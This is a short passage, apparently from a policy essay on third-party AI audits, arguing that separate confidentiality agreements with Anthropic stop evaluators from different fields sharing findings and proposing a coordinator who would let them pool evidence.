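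The evaluators may not work as a team. If each has its own confidentiality agreement with Anthropic, a biologist at one organisation may not be allowed to share findings with an alignment researcher at another. Only employees of Anthropic, the company under audit, could then see all the findings. Letting evaluators share evidence, under a coordinator who knows something about each field, would cost much less than training a new group of generalists.
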